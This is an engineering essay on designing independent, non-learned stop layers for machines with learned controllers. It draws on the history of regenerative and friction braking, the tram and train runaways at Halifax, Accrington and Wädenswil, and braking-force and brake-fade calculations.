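# Independent Stop Layers for Learned Controllers: Lessons from Regenerative Braking

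## How regenerative and friction brakes share the work

A stop layer is a separate, non-learned mechanism that can bring a machine to a safe state whatever its main controller does. A safe state is one the machine can stay in without causing harm, such as standing still with the brakes on. Here, the main controller is learned, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include a neural network that steers a delivery robot and a car's controller trained on recordings of human drivers. Engineers want a simpler mechanism alongside such a controller because nobody can read it line by line and confirm that it will always stop the machine in time.

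Electric vehicles have had a comparable pair of brakes for more than a century. A regenerative brake runs the drive motor as a generator and sends the electricity to a supply line or battery. A friction brake presses a block, pad or shoe against a wheel, disc, drum or rail and turns motion into heat. In a typical electric car, the regenerative brake does much of the everyday slowing because it recovers energy and reduces pad wear. The friction brake adds force in a hard stop and still works if the motor fails.

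### From motor to generator

A motor and a generator are virtually the same machine: in both, a set of coils called the armature turns close to magnets. Whyte (1911), in *Electricity in Locomotion*, repeats a story from a Paris exhibition of 1879, where someone coupled a spare generator to a running one by mistake and found it spinning as a motor. The reverse also works. A coil that moves through a magnetic field produces a voltage, even while the machine is working as a motor. This voltage, the back EMF (electromotive force), opposes the supply, and the current depends on the difference between the two:

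*I* = (*E* − *V*) / *R*

Here *E* is the back EMF, *V* the supply voltage, *R* the circuit resistance and *I* the current from the motor to the line. The back EMF is *E* = *k*Φω, where *k* is a constant of the machine, Φ the strength of the magnetic field and ω the speed of rotation. The torque on the shaft is *k*Φ*I*. While *E* is less than *V*, current flows into the motor and drives the wheels. When *E* exceeds *V*, the current and torque reverse, and the motor slows the vehicle, sending energy from its motion to the line.

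Commercial Motor's *The Principle of Regenerative Braking* (1935) describes how a driver controls a trolleybus, a bus powered by overhead wires, here at 500 volts. At about 15 mph on a level road, the back EMF limits the speed, so the driver weakens the motor's field to go faster. Going downhill, the driver strengthens the field again, which raises the back EMF above the line voltage and sends current back to the wires. As the bus slows, the driver keeps strengthening the field until it reaches its maximum.

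Some illustrative round figures show why that limit matters. Suppose a ten-tonne bus at 25 mph generates 550 volts on a 500-volt line, through half an ohm of resistance. The current is 100 amperes. The motor takes 55 kilowatts out of the bus's motion, of which 50 reach the line and 5 heat the circuit, and the bus slows by about half a metre per second every second. If the bus slows to 20 mph with the field unchanged, the back EMF drops to 440 volts, below the line voltage, and the machine becomes a motor again and pushes the bus forward. To keep braking with the motor, the driver must strengthen the field by at least 14 per cent, but at some speed the field is already at full strength. According to Bell's *Notes on London's Regenerative Braking*, London's trolleybuses reached that point at about 20 mph.

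### How the electric brake is lost

The supply line or battery also has to be able to take the electricity a regenerative brake produces, an ability engineers call receptivity. Commercial Motor describes a trial in which two vehicles braking down a long hill powered a third vehicle part of the way up it, with no current from the main supply. In daily service, supply and demand match less neatly. Another vehicle in the same electrical section has to be drawing power at that moment, as Bell explains, or the substation has to absorb the surplus. London's older substations included rotating machines that could do so, but the rectifiers that replaced such machines from the 1930s could not without extra equipment.

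When nothing on the line uses the regenerated current, the line voltage rises. A retired electrician told Bell that the voltage on a nominal 600-volt system had reached 1,000 volts, enough to blow the bulbs in the depots. Each bus had a relay that stopped it when the voltage was too high. When several buses stopped together, the repair crew looked for the one still running, because its relay had to be the faulty one. This account is one man's memory, passed on decades later, but the 1935 article also lists dangerously high line voltage among the system's drawbacks. Similarly, a car battery that is full or very cold can accept little charge, so the car's computer reduces regeneration.

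An open circuit is worse because the braking force disappears at once. If a fuse blows or a wire breaks, *R* in the formula becomes effectively infinite and the current falls to zero. The motor still turns and produces a voltage, but without current it can't slow the shaft, and on a downhill grade the vehicle starts to speed up.

One remedy is a rheostatic brake, which sends the current through resistors on the vehicle and turns its energy into heat, so it needs no receptive line. (Diesel-electric locomotives use the same method, called dynamic braking, though that term also covers regenerative braking.) With no supply voltage to overcome, the current is *E*/*R* and the twisting force is (*k*Φ)²ω/*R*. For a fixed field and resistance, halving the speed halves the force. The driver can compensate by cutting out resistance step by step, and Bell gives 2 or 3 mph as the lower limit in London.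 At standstill ω is zero, so there is no braking force whatever the resistance.

The New Zealand Royal Commission's *Auckland City and Suburban Electric Tramways* (1910) describes a test in which a magnetic brake limited a tram's speed on a hill but could not hold it still. In this type of brake, current from the motors also energises magnets that grip the rails. On a gradient of 1 in 14 in Dunedin, the commissioners set the brake to its last notch and released the hand brake. The tram rolled off, reached about 5 mph and stopped. After a short rest it rolled off again, and it kept repeating this cycle.

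The magnetic brake also had an upper speed limit. Above roughly 20 mph, current flashed around the commutators (the rotating contacts of the motors), and the cars skidded and lurched. The commissioners considered this a real danger on steep routes where drivers descended on another brake and kept the magnetic one in reserve. If the brake in use failed at 10 mph on Auckland's steepest test hill, the car would reach the magnetic brake's 20 mph limit in about four and a half seconds.

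The magnetic field can also fail. On British trolleybuses, the overhead line powered the winding that produced the field. If the trolley poles came off the wires or the power failed, the bus lost both its regenerative brake and its ordinary rheostatic brake, even though the rheostatic brake sent no current to the line. Some buses for steep hills avoided this with a "coasting" brake, which connected the motor as a self-excited generator, one that builds its field from its own current. This brake held the bus Bell rode to about 10 mph. Self-excitation could fail too, and Wellington's tramway officials told the commission of motors that would not excite after a car had stood in the shed. Many modern electric cars use permanent magnets, which need no current to make a field, but braking with the motor still depends on working power electronics.

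Modern electronics have also lowered the minimum speed for motor braking. Some electric cars can stop completely using only the motor, with the controller feeding it just enough current to oppose the last of the motion. The dependence on outside power remains. Under the European rolling-stock rules on EUR-Lex (2025), a train's builder may count the electric brake towards emergency braking only after a safety analysis of its complete loss. If the brake needs voltage from the external supply, and nothing on the train controls the hazard of losing that supply, the builder must leave the brake out of the emergency braking figure.

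### The friction brakes

Early British trams inherited their main brake from horse trams. According to Prentice's *Starting & Stopping*, the driver turned a crank at the top of a vertical shaft, which wound up a chain under the floor. The chain pulled on rods and beams, which pressed iron shoes against the wheel treads. A foot-operated catch held the brake on for parking. The brake worked without the motor or the electricity supply, but all of its force came from the driver's arms. The New Zealand commissioners judged it unsuitable for the everyday control of cars above 15 tons, because no driver should have to pull repeatedly with more than 100 pounds of force.

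For steep hills the Board of Trade, which regulated British tramways, usually also required a slipper brake, a block that presses directly on the rail. The driver wound it on with a separate hand wheel at the top of the hill and left it on all the way down. It had to be separate from the usual brakes, and the New Zealand Royal Commission praised the hand-worked version for its "complete independence of all other brakes". The brakes were not fully independent, though, because a block pressing down on the rail takes weight off the wheels, which then grip less well. Hansard (1908) records that in May 1908 the MP C. E. Price asked whether the government would make an "independently-acting emergency brake" compulsory on every tramway in the country. The minister replied that two industry committees were looking into brakes.

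In a modern car, the brake pedal pushes fluid through pipes to each wheel, where pistons press pads against a disc or shoes against the inside of a drum. The fluid runs in two separate circuits, so one leak does not disable the brakes on every wheel. These friction brakes act on all four wheels, while the motor of a two-wheel-drive car can brake only the wheels it drives. Both kinds of braking rely on the grip between tyre and road, so both can fail to slow the car on ice.

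The division of work between the two brakes varies with speed. The transit-vehicle patent *Brake control apparatus and method* recommends mostly electric braking at high speed and more friction braking as the vehicle slows, which engineers call brake blending. Long descents heat brake shoes until they grip poorly, so a train that descends mainly on its motors keeps its friction brakes cool for an emergency. Cars on the Snaefell mountain line on the Isle of Man used to descend with a friction brake clamped to a central rail. Since 1982 they have used rheostatic braking and kept the old brake for emergencies only.

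### Brakes that apply themselves

A hand brake does nothing until someone pulls it, whereas a fail-safe brake is designed to enter a safe state when it loses power, pressure or signal. The best-known fail-safe brake is the automatic air brake on trains.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder (R19C0015)* (2022) explains how air brakes work on freight trains. Compressors on the locomotives pump air into a pipe that runs the length of the train, raising its pressure to about 90 pounds per square inch, and the pipe fills reservoirs on every car. The brakes stay off as long as the pipe holds its pressure. To brake, the driver lets some air out of the pipe. The drop in pressure causes a valve on each car to send air from that car's reservoir into a cylinder, which pushes the shoes against the wheels. If two cars separate and the hose between them disconnects, the pipe empties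 and every car brakes as hard as it can. The pressure drop travels at 900 to 950 feet per second, so it takes about six seconds to travel the length of a mile-long train.

The pipe therefore signals continuously that the train may move, and the loss of that signal is the command to stop. The EUR-Lex text makes this a general requirement. If the brake's control line breaks accidentally, the brakes must apply on all vehicles, and the train must carry enough stored energy, distributed along its length, to apply them.

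The air brake is fail-safe against a broken pipe but not against empty reservoirs. After a release, the system needs time to recharge, and if the driver brakes again too soon, the brakes may not apply or may release shortly afterwards. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada warns that when the pipe is already below 45 pounds per square inch, a sudden loss of pressure cannot be relied on to start an emergency application.

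A brake applied by springs can still work when its power supply fails. In the Spencer-Dawson tram brake, patented in 1911, springs held a track brake on and oil pressure lifted it off, so a loss of oil pressure stopped the tram. Under the European rules, if the energy supply fails, the friction part of a train's main brake must hold the train on a 4 per cent slope for at least two hours. The parking brake must keep applying its force indefinitely with no energy on board.

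### The parts of a stop layer

Protective systems in process plants, such as refineries, have a standard division into input elements, a logic solver and final elements (Lundteigen, 2026). In one example from Lundteigen's course *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a gauge measures the pressure in a tank, the logic solver compares the reading with a fixed limit, and a valve closes when the reading passes it. In a stop layer, the corresponding parts are a sensor, a trigger and an actuator. The trigger determines when the layer acts, and it may be a person, a switch or a fixed rule.

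Brakes need a fourth entry, the energy source. The rheostatic brake on the London trolleybus, for example, had its own resistors, but a power cut still disabled it. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lists "independent utilities" among the precautions against failures that disable several protections at once.

| Brake | Sensor | Trigger | Actuator | Energy source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
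| Hand wheel brake | Driver's eyes | Driver | Chain, rods and wheel shoes | Driver's muscles |
| Automatic air brake | Driver's eyes; valve on each car | Driver, or a fixed response to falling pressure | Cylinder and wheel shoes | Compressed air on each car |
| Spencer-Dawson brake | Driver's eyes; oil pressure against the springs | Driver, or loss of oil pressure | Shoe on the rail | Springs |
| Regenerative brake, London trolleybus | Driver's eyes | Driver | Drive motor | The bus's own motion, with field current from the overhead line |

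The driver appears in every row of the table. On a tram with two brakes, the same person usually worked both, so the brakes were mechanically independent but relied on one person to apply them. Lundteigen applies a stricter standard that requires independent systems to each have their own input elements, logic and final elements, but also accepts that designers in some fields, such as railway signalling, cannot always separate control from safety.

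A machine with a learned controller raises the same design problem, and the braking arrangement suggests letting the learned controller do the everyday work with something simple behind it. It is unclear whether a non-learned stop layer would do for a learned controller what the friction brake does for the regenerative one. It may not, because a learned controller can fail by driving the machine forward at full power in a situation nobody thought to test, whereas a regenerative brake usually fails by just not braking, for reasons an engineer can list in advance. Even in electric vehicles, a second brake has not always prevented runaways.

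## Three runaways: Halifax 1904, Accrington 1911, Wädenswil 1948

In 1904 a tram ran away down a hill in Halifax, in the north of England, because its motors had stopped braking. In 1911 another ran away in Accrington, about 20 miles to the west, because its motors had begun to drive it downhill. In 1948 a train ran away into the Swiss town of Wädenswil because the driver, who meant to brake with the motors, was applying power. The Halifax tram had a second brake besides its motors, and the other two vehicles almost certainly did too. Anyone designing a stop layer needs to know why those brakes did not prevent the runaways.

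### Raworth's system

Both trams used the regenerative system of John Smith Raworth, a British engineer and technical director of British Electric Traction. The company's tramways mostly had to buy their electricity from local authorities at a high price, and a tram that returned current to the line would reduce the bill. Prentice, in *The Raworth Demi-car*, traces the system from experiments with two sets of equipment at Devonport in 1902 to the supply of some 93 sets to nine tramways for their existing trams. Raworth also designed the "demi-car", a small single-deck tram that one person could operate at about half the cost of a normal one, but only 23 ever ran.

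Trams of the time usually had series motors, in which the same current flows through the armature and the field winding. These are awkward for regeneration because the magnetic field disappears as the current falls to zero between driving and braking. Raworth used shunt motors, whose field winding has its own connection across the supply, or compound motors, which have both kinds of winding. Their field stays in place while the armature current reverses. But the armature also stays connected to the line during braking, so the motor can go back to driving if its back EMF drops.

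On the first demi-cars, the driver pushed a single handle forward to accelerate and pulled it back to brake. Prentice compares the handle to a ship's telegraph. Later cars had a rotating drum with a loose ring of contacts that lagged behind the handle, so the same handle position could connect the motors in two ways, depending on which way the driver had last turned it.

Commercial Motor's *Regeneration on Trolley-buses* (1933) explains the purpose of the ring. A tram with two motors starts with them in series and runs faster with them in parallel. On a 500-volt line, changing to parallel raises each motor's voltage from 250 to 500. The back EMF has to rise to match, which takes a strong field. When the driver changes back to series, two motors producing 500 volts each would together set 1,000 volts against the 500-volt line, so the field has to be weak. The ring supplied a strong field for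 the change to parallel and a weak one for the change back. The article judges that Raworth's system would have caused trouble even with the best motors of 1933, though the article also favours a later system from the bus builder Guy Motors.

### Halifax: the current had nowhere to go

Halifax received two demi-cars, numbers 95 and 96, in the autumn of 1904. On 14 October car 95 ran away down Horton Street, which has a gradient of 1 in 14, and collided with car 96. Two people were hurt, including the driver of car 95.

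Lieutenant-Colonel Druitt investigated for the Board of Trade. According to Prentice, he found that the circuit breaker at the power station, an automatic switch that cuts off the current to protect equipment, had opened. The line could no longer absorb the power the motors generated, so the motors could not brake. This could happen without any fault on the car, and the driver could not see the breaker.

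A shunt motor that is cut off from the line can still excite itself and produce a voltage. The designers of the Guy system allowed for this about twenty years later. If the supply failed while one of their trolleybuses was coasting fast, the equipment automatically put a high resistance in series with the field winding. The resistance protected the motor by keeping the voltage down, but it did not slow the bus.

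Opening the breaker on Horton Street removed the tram's brake. Opening a breaker normally makes electrical equipment safer, and it would have done so on a level road, where a tram without power rolls to a stop. An emergency stop button that only cuts the motor supply has the same weakness on a delivery robot that uses its motors to hold its speed on ramps, so the robot needs a brake that comes on when the power goes off.

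Car 95 had an emergency brake, but its driver did not know how to engage it correctly, and Druitt blamed the Halifax management for poor instruction. The type of brake is unclear. The similar demi-cars at Gravesend had a handbrake wheel beside the controller, so car 95 probably had one too, but a tram driver would normally know how to use a handbrake. Druitt's finding better fits a less familiar device, perhaps a controller position that disconnected the motors from the line and sent their current through resistors.

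If that guess is right, the emergency brake was less independent than it sounds. It would have worked with the power station cut off, but only if the motors could maintain their own magnetic field, and a fault in the motors could have disabled both brakes. Engineers call this a common cause, meaning one event or defect that disables both the main system and its backup. If the emergency brake was mechanical, the open breaker did not affect it, and only the driver's training was missing.

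In either case the driver had to notice that the motors were no longer braking, remember that there was another brake and work out how to use it. A car rolling freely on a gradient of 1 in 14 gains about 1.5 mph every second, so ten seconds of confusion would add about 15 mph. On an ordinary tram a conductor could wind on the hand brake at the other end, but Raworth had designed the demi-car to run without a conductor, so there may have been nobody else to help.

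The car was also new to the town. Raworth had registered a company to sell the system only two weeks before the accident. His son Alfred accompanied new cars and trained the drivers, but it is unclear whether he had trained this driver. Halifax repaired both cars, and Raworth went on selling the system for several more years. At this stage Druitt faulted the instruction rather than regenerative braking, which he had praised when he first inspected it.

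### Accrington: the motor drove the car downhill

At 11 pm on 11 November 1911, tram 14 from nearby Rawtenstall ran away on Manchester Road in Accrington, a single-track hill. It jumped the points at a passing loop and crashed into car 11, which was waiting there, injuring twenty people. Druitt found that a fault in the motor windings had made the motor run at speed instead of braking, and that this could happen again.

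Prentice does not identify the faulty winding, but a weakened magnetic field would have this effect. The table shows the result if the motor of the ten-tonne bus in the earlier example loses part of its field at 25 mph, with the full-field braking force set at 100.

| Field strength | Back EMF | Current | Force on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 550 V | 100 A to the line | 100, braking |
| 91% | 500 V | None | None |
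| 80% | 440 V | 120 A from the line | 96, driving |
| 45% | 248 V | 505 A from the line | 227, driving |
| 0% | 0 V | 1,000 A from the line | None |

Losing a fifth of the field is enough to turn the braking force into an almost equal force in the opposite direction. The effect on the bus is as if the hill had become steeper by about 1 in 20. A partial loss is also more dangerous than a complete one. With no field, the motor produces no force, and the enormous current would quickly blow a fuse or open a breaker. With 80 per cent of the field left, the current is not much larger than in ordinary driving, so a fuse might well not blow.

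A compound motor can keep driving even after losing its shunt winding completely, because the series winding still produces a field. Commercial Motor reports that when the designers of the Guy trolleybus cut out its shunt winding, the machine "ran well as a straight-series motor". It lost only the speed regulation that the shunt winding had provided. That is a good result on a test bench, but when a tram in the same condition goes downhill, its motor adds to its speed.

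The 1933 article also describes how a control system can damage a shunt winding by interrupting its current, which produces a heavy flash and strains the insulation. To avoid this, the Guy system short-circuited the winding. It is not known whether such strain had damaged car 14.

Prentice also doesn't mention a second brake on car 14. But British electric trams had hand brakes, and the Board of Trade usually required a slipper brake as well on steep hills, so the car almost certainly had at least one brake that did not use the motor. It is unclear whether the driver applied it, or how hard. While the motor stayed connected, this driver had to overcome the motor as well as the hill, unlike the driver at Halifax.

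The first step was therefore to cut the power, which would not have helped at Halifax. It would also have gone against habit, because the driver of a regenerative tram slows down by keeping the motors connected, and switching them off feels like giving up a brake. The two failures could seem much the same to a driver at first, since in both the car went faster when the driver asked for braking. Switching off the motors and then applying a mechanical brake is the right response to both, so a stop layer can take both steps every time without diagnosing the failure.

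### Druitt's verdict and the end of Raworth's system

After Accrington, Druitt went beyond the fault in car 14 and judged regenerative cars less suitable for hills than ordinary trams. Prentice calls this "somewhat sweeping and inaccurate". Nine tramways had bought the equipment, and two accidents are weak evidence of how safe it was unless we know how many miles the regenerative cars had run and how often ordinary trams ran away over the same distance. Ordinary trams ran away too, which is partly why Parliament was discussing emergency brakes in 1908.

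Druitt's narrower warning, that the fault could recur, has held up better. Commercial Motor's *Electric Braking on the Modern Trolleybus* (1948) describes the same danger 37 years later. If the motor's armature is still connected to the power supply during electric braking, a fault can make the motor drive the vehicle, with "serious consequences". But the article discusses rheostatic brakes, which return no power to the line. The danger at Accrington thus came from leaving the motor connected to a power source during braking. Druitt was right about the hazard, but it was not limited to regenerative brakes, which need that connection, because some other electric brakes had it as well.

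Some histories say that an embargo on regenerative trams followed the accident. Prentice describes no formal ban, only Druitt's opinion and the removal of the equipment from the trams, including the demi-cars. The lack of a formal ban may have made little practical difference. Druitt was an inspector for the department that regulated tramways, and a manager who kept the equipment on a hilly route after such a report would have found that decision hard to defend if another accident happened.

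Raworth decided to wind up the company at the end of 1911, less than two months after the collision. The company was already weak. In 1907 a competitor, Johnson-Lundell, had sued it for patent infringement, and the case lasted until October 1908. Johnson-Lundell effectively went out of business, while Raworth had to leave expensive offices in Westminster for cheaper ones in Manchester. The accident and Druitt's report put an end to the system, but a richer company might have tried to correct the fault and persuade the inspector.

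### How regeneration came back

Regenerative braking returned on trolleybuses in about 1926, when Guy Motors built one for Wolverhampton. According to Commercial Motor, its braking caused so much alarm at first that it was nearly taken out of service. Owen Silvers, the town's transport manager, kept it in service, and Wolverhampton later chose the system for all its new trolleybuses. A demonstration on Paris trams in 1930 attracted wide interest. By 1933 several other manufacturers were offering regenerative trolleybuses, and British tramways were also starting to use regeneration again.

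A trolleybus was an easier vehicle to start with because its equipment did not have to switch motors between series and parallel, so it needed no loose ring. A 10-ton trolleybus has 467,600 foot-pounds of kinetic energy at 25 mph and 146,600 at 14 mph. Commercial Motor estimated that when the bus slowed from 25 mph to 14 mph, regeneration returned to the line at least half of the energy it lost, or about a third of what it had at 25 mph.

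By 1948 rheostatic braking had become more popular. According to a Commercial Motor article that year, sparing the brake drums now mattered more than saving electricity, and returning current to the supply had become less practical. Crompton Parkinson, a manufacturer, offered a design that also addressed the fault behind the Accrington runaway. When the driver braked, two switches disconnected the armature from the line before its current went through the resistors. A fault in the field winding could then weaken the brake, but it could not make the motor drive the bus, because the armature had no supply.

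However, its field winding still took current from the overhead line. The design therefore prevented unwanted driving but, like earlier trolleybus equipment, left the bus without an electric brake if the line went dead.

### Wädenswil: braking with the switch set to power

The railway into Wädenswil, on Lake Zürich, descends at 5 per cent (1 in 20) for most of the last stretch. A trial train had run away there in 1876, before the line opened. To slow down, it had ordinary brakes and a special roller that engaged with the track. The roller disengaged, and the brakes failed on the way down, probably because oil had leaked onto the wheels and rails. The train entered Wädenswil at an estimated 120 km/h. The railway abandoned the roller and ran ordinary trains on the slope, with electric ones from 1939.

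On 22 February 1948, a sports special from Sattel to Zürich came down the line into Wädenswil with its motor control set to power, although the driver meant to use the regenerative brake. The train was diverted into a siding to keep it from hitting other trains. It passed the buffer stop at 60 km/h and ran into the office building of a fruit and wine cooperative. Either 21 or 22 people died, depending on the account.

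Descriptions of the control differ slightly. In one, a separate switch determined whether the main handle applied power or braked with the motors, and the driver had not set the switch to braking. In the other, the only detail given is that the regenerative brake was in its "power" position. The two are compatible, but the separate switch explains the mistake better, because the handle's effect then depends on a setting the driver chose earlier, perhaps some way back up the line, and the handle may feel the same in either mode.

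The train could run away without any fault in the motors or their supply, because the motors were responding correctly to the controls. This kind of error is also hard to correct, because the natural response to a brake that seems weak is to apply more of it. With the switch set to power, moving the handle further makes the train go faster, so the brake seems even weaker. The driver has to stop and question whether the switch is in the right mode while the train is speeding up.

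Raworth's first controller made this mistake less likely because the driver pushed the handle to accelerate and pulled it to brake. This would not have protected against the fault at Accrington, where pulling the handle could still have produced driving force. Even a clear control shows only what the motor has been commanded to do, so the driver can learn what it is doing only from the motion of the vehicle.

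The train almost certainly had air brakes, as Swiss passenger trains did by then. It is unclear when the driver applied them, or whether the power was still on at the time. Both would have greatly affected the stopping distance. Suppose a train's air brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second on level track. From 60 km/h it stops in about 140 metres. On a downhill slope of 1 in 20 it needs about 270 metres. If its motors are also pushing it forward at 0.3 metres per second every second, it needs about 660 metres. A fully working air brake could therefore fail to stop a train in the space available if the driver applied it late and left the power on.

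### Why the second brakes did not stop them

At Halifax the motors stopped braking, at Accrington their braking turned into thrust, and at Wädenswil the driver was mistaken about which mode they were in. A second brake could have helped in each case, but the requirements differed. After a loss of braking, it has to hold the vehicle on the hill without relying on the failed supply. Against thrust, it also has to cut off the motor or overpower it. When the driver is wrong about the mode, another person or a device has to detect that the second brake is needed.

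In all three runaways the driver had to trigger the second brake, so its use depended on what the driver knew. The Halifax driver did not know how to use the emergency brake, and the Wädenswil driver did not know that the motors were not braking at all.

A learned controller can fail in similar ways. Its software can crash and leave a robot rolling down a ramp. It can command power instead of braking, with the same result as at Accrington but no damaged winding for engineers to find. And a supervisor can wrongly believe that the controller is in charge of stopping. A second brake deals with the first failure if it comes on by itself. For the others, the stop layer must also be able to prevent the controller from driving the robot, without waiting for a request from the controller or a mistaken supervisor.

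| Runaway | What the motors did | Second brake | Why it did not stop the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halifax, 1904 | Stopped braking when the power-station breaker opened | An emergency brake of uncertain type, and probably a hand brake | The driver did not know how to engage the emergency brake |
| Accrington, 1911 | Drove the tram after a fault in the windings | Almost certainly a hand brake, perhaps also a slipper brake | Uncertain; the brake had to overcome the motor as well as the hill while the power was on |
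| Wädenswil, 1948 | Drove the train because the control was set to power | Almost certainly air brakes | Uncertain; the driver's belief that the motors were braking may have delayed their use |

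## Specifying the stop: a safe state and enough force

The designer of a stop layer has to choose the state it should bring the machine to, then check that the layer has enough force to do so. For most wheeled vehicles that state is a standstill, and the check is a short calculation. The calculation has to cover conditions after a failure, including a main controller that is still driving the machine, because these can require far more force than any ordinary stop.

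### The force a stop needs

Consider a vehicle of mass *m* running down a slope at an angle *θ* to the horizontal. Gravity pulls it along the slope with a force of *mg* sin *θ*, where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. If the motors are also driving it downhill, their thrust *T* adds to the pull. To slow the vehicle at a rate *a*, the brakes must overcome both and supply a further *ma*:

*F* ≥ *mg* sin *θ* + *T* + *ma*

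If *a* is zero, the brakes only keep the vehicle from speeding up. Air drag and rolling resistance help slightly, so leaving them out of the calculation errs on the safe side.

A 200-tonne train on a 5 per cent grade, as steep as the line into Wädenswil, needs about 98 kilonewtons (kN) of braking force to hold its speed. Slowing it by half a metre per second every second takes another 100 kN. Motor thrust varies from train to train, but any train that can climb this grade must have motors that push with more than 98 kN. Suppose the motors can push with 120 kN at speeds up to 30 km/h. Above that speed, their power of 1,000 kilowatts limits the thrust, which drops to 60 kN at 60 km/h.

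| Motors | Gravity | Thrust | Slowing at 0.5 m/s² | Braking force needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 98 kN | 0 | 100 kN | 198 kN |
| Full power at 60 km/h | 98 kN | 60 kN | 100 kN | 258 kN |
| Full power at 30 km/h or less | 98 kN | 120 kN | 100 kN | 318 kN |

Brakes that supply 200 kN are just strong enough with the motors off. With the motors at full power, they slow the train from 60 km/h to about 35 km/h and no further, because by then the thrust has grown to 102 kN and the forces balance. The train carries on at 35 km/h with its brakes fully on until it reaches the bottom of the hill or the brakes weaken. (The stopping distance of 660 metres in the Wädenswil example assumed a constant thrust. With motors like these, the train would not have stopped at all.)

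Thrust matters even more in a light machine with strong motors. A 50-kilogram delivery robot descending a 1-in-12 wheelchair ramp might have motors that can push with 150 newtons. With the motors off, the brake needs 41 newtons to counter gravity and 100 to slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, for a total of 141. If the motors are pushing at full thrust, the total rises to 291 newtons, more than half of which counters the motors.

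Grip limits any brake that works through the wheels. If the coefficient of friction between wheel and rail is lower than the gradient, the vehicle slides downhill even with every wheel locked. The coefficient for steel wheels is perhaps 0.3 on a dry rail, but it can drop to 0.1 or less on a wet or leaf-covered one. The 198 kN in the first row of the table already requires a coefficient of 0.1 at every wheel on the train. A bigger brake cylinder would not help on a slippery rail, so a designer has to find another surface to grip, reduce the speed or keep the vehicle off the hill.

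### Heat and fade

A brake strong enough for one stop can still overheat and fail on a long hill. The heating rate is the braking force multiplied by the speed. When the example train holds 60 km/h on the grade with its friction brakes alone, they absorb about 1.6 megawatts. Every kilometre of descent adds 98 megajoules, three and a half times the energy of a stop from 60 km/h on level track. If that heat goes into 40 wheels, each with 150 kilograms of steel near the tread, the steel warms by about 35°C per kilometre, before any cooling.

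Engineers call the loss of force in a hot brake "fade". Hot shoes and pads grip less well, and a hot drum expands away from its shoes. In a car, the brake fluid can also boil, so that the pedal compresses vapour instead of pushing the pistons.

Brake fade is particularly dangerous when the motors are on. At the balance speed of 35 km/h, the example train's brakes absorb about 2 megawatts of heat. If they lose a fifth of their force, the balance speed rises to 58 km/h and the heating rises to 2.6 megawatts, so the brakes fade further. With the motors off, the same faded brakes would stop the train from 60 km/h in about 450 metres.

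Because heating depends on speed, a speed limit on a hill is also part of the brake's specification. Suppose the friction brakes of the example train can shed 1 megawatt of heat indefinitely. On their own, they can hold the train at 37 km/h. If the motors brake too and take another megawatt, the train can descend at 73 km/h. But if the motors stop braking at that speed, the friction brakes have to absorb twice as much heat as they can shed.

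In 2000, a loaded freight train run by the American railway CSX Transportation ran away and derailed at Bloomington, Maryland. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2002) found that CSX had relied on dynamic braking when it set the speed limit for a 17-mile grade, and that the limit was too high for heavily loaded trains to stop safely on air brakes alone. Federal regulators did not accept dynamic brakes as a basis for maximum speeds because they can fail without warning. On this train, a defective cable between the locomotives had left only one of the three producing any dynamic braking.

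The NTSB report also raised the question of what drivers know about the condition of the dynamic brake before and while they use it. That knowledge would have helped at Bloomington only if the driver had it before the train was going too fast. A lower speed limit would have worked even without that knowledge. Similarly, the designer of a stop layer can't count on a learned controller to take ramps slowly, even if it normally does, and should either size the brake for the highest speed the machine can reach or enforce a lower limit by separate means.

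### Cutting the power before braking

On 15 May 2001 a freight train left a yard near Toledo, Ohio, with nobody on board. Its locomotive, CSX 8888, was at full power with its own brakes fully on. Chrontime's *CSX 8888 Runaway Investigation* (2001) reproduces the federal investigators' report, which describes how this happened.

The driver was moving 47 cars weighing 2,898 tons and had reached 11 mph when a set of points ahead turned out to be set the wrong way. As is normal in yard work, nobody had connected the air hoses between the locomotive and the cars, so only the locomotive could brake. The driver applied its brakes fully and also let air out of the brake pipe, but this second step had no effect because the pipe was not connected to the cars.

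The driver then tried to add the dynamic brake. On this locomotive the throttle handle controls both power and dynamic braking, depending on the position of a selector lever. The driver did not move the selector all the way to braking, so putting the throttle in notch 8 gave maximum power instead of maximum braking. The diesel engine speeds up in both modes, and at low speed a driver who doesn't check the load meter may struggle to tell them apart. The dynamic brake would have done little anyway, since it is ineffective on this type of locomotive below about 10 mph.

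The train was moving at about 8 mph when the driver jumped down, ran ahead and moved the points just in time. By then it had sped up to 12 mph. The driver caught the handrail, was dragged about 80 feet and let go.

In its first account, given the next day, CSX said that the driver had set two of the three brakes correctly and then pulled the throttle instead of the dynamic brake lever, according to ABC News' *Runaway Train Blamed on Human Error*. The federal report is more useful to a designer because it explains that one of those two brakes was not connected to anything, and that the driver moved the correct handle for braking while it was in the wrong mode, much as at Wädenswil.

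The train covered 66 miles in just under two hours. Railway staff put a portable derailer on the track, but the train knocked it aside. The crew of another locomotive then chased the train, coupled to its last car at 51 mph and used their dynamic brake to slow it to about 11 mph. A manager ran alongside, climbed aboard and shut the throttle, and the train soon stopped. The brake shoes on 8888 had worn down to the beams that held them.

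The locomotive made up only about 6 per cent of the train's weight, so its brakes were weak for a train that heavy even without the motors working against them. The motors were turning the same wheels with about 3,000 horsepower, and the brakes wore away. By the time the manager reached the cab, 8888 had no working friction brake, but closing the throttle was enough to end the runaway while the other locomotive held the train back.

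CSX 8888 also carried a device that could have cut the power. Its alerter required the driver to press a switch, usually about every 40 seconds. If the driver did not respond, the alerter would apply the brakes and shut off the motors. But pressure in the locomotive's brake cylinders disabled the alerter, presumably because a driver who has just applied the brakes is awake and a locomotive with its brakes on is stopping. When the driver applied the brakes fully, the alerter switched off. The investigators concluded that if the driver had not done so, the alerter would have stopped the train.

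The federal report calls a repetition highly unlikely because it would take six errors in sequence, but one hurried person made all six within a short time. The railway could have prevented the runaway by having the brake handle shut off the motors, even if all six errors had still occurred.

Many passenger trains have an interlock of this kind. It would be a nuisance for North American freight drivers, because they cannot partly release the air brakes on their cars. A driver who has braked slightly too hard on a hill may therefore leave the brakes on and add power to keep the train moving. But BLET, the American train drivers' union, reports that the NTSB criticised a CSX rule on this practice because it did not take speed into account, so a driver could follow the rule and still overheat the brakes. One compromise is to cut the power only in an emergency brake application. A stop layer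 acts only in emergencies, so it can cut the power every time it acts.

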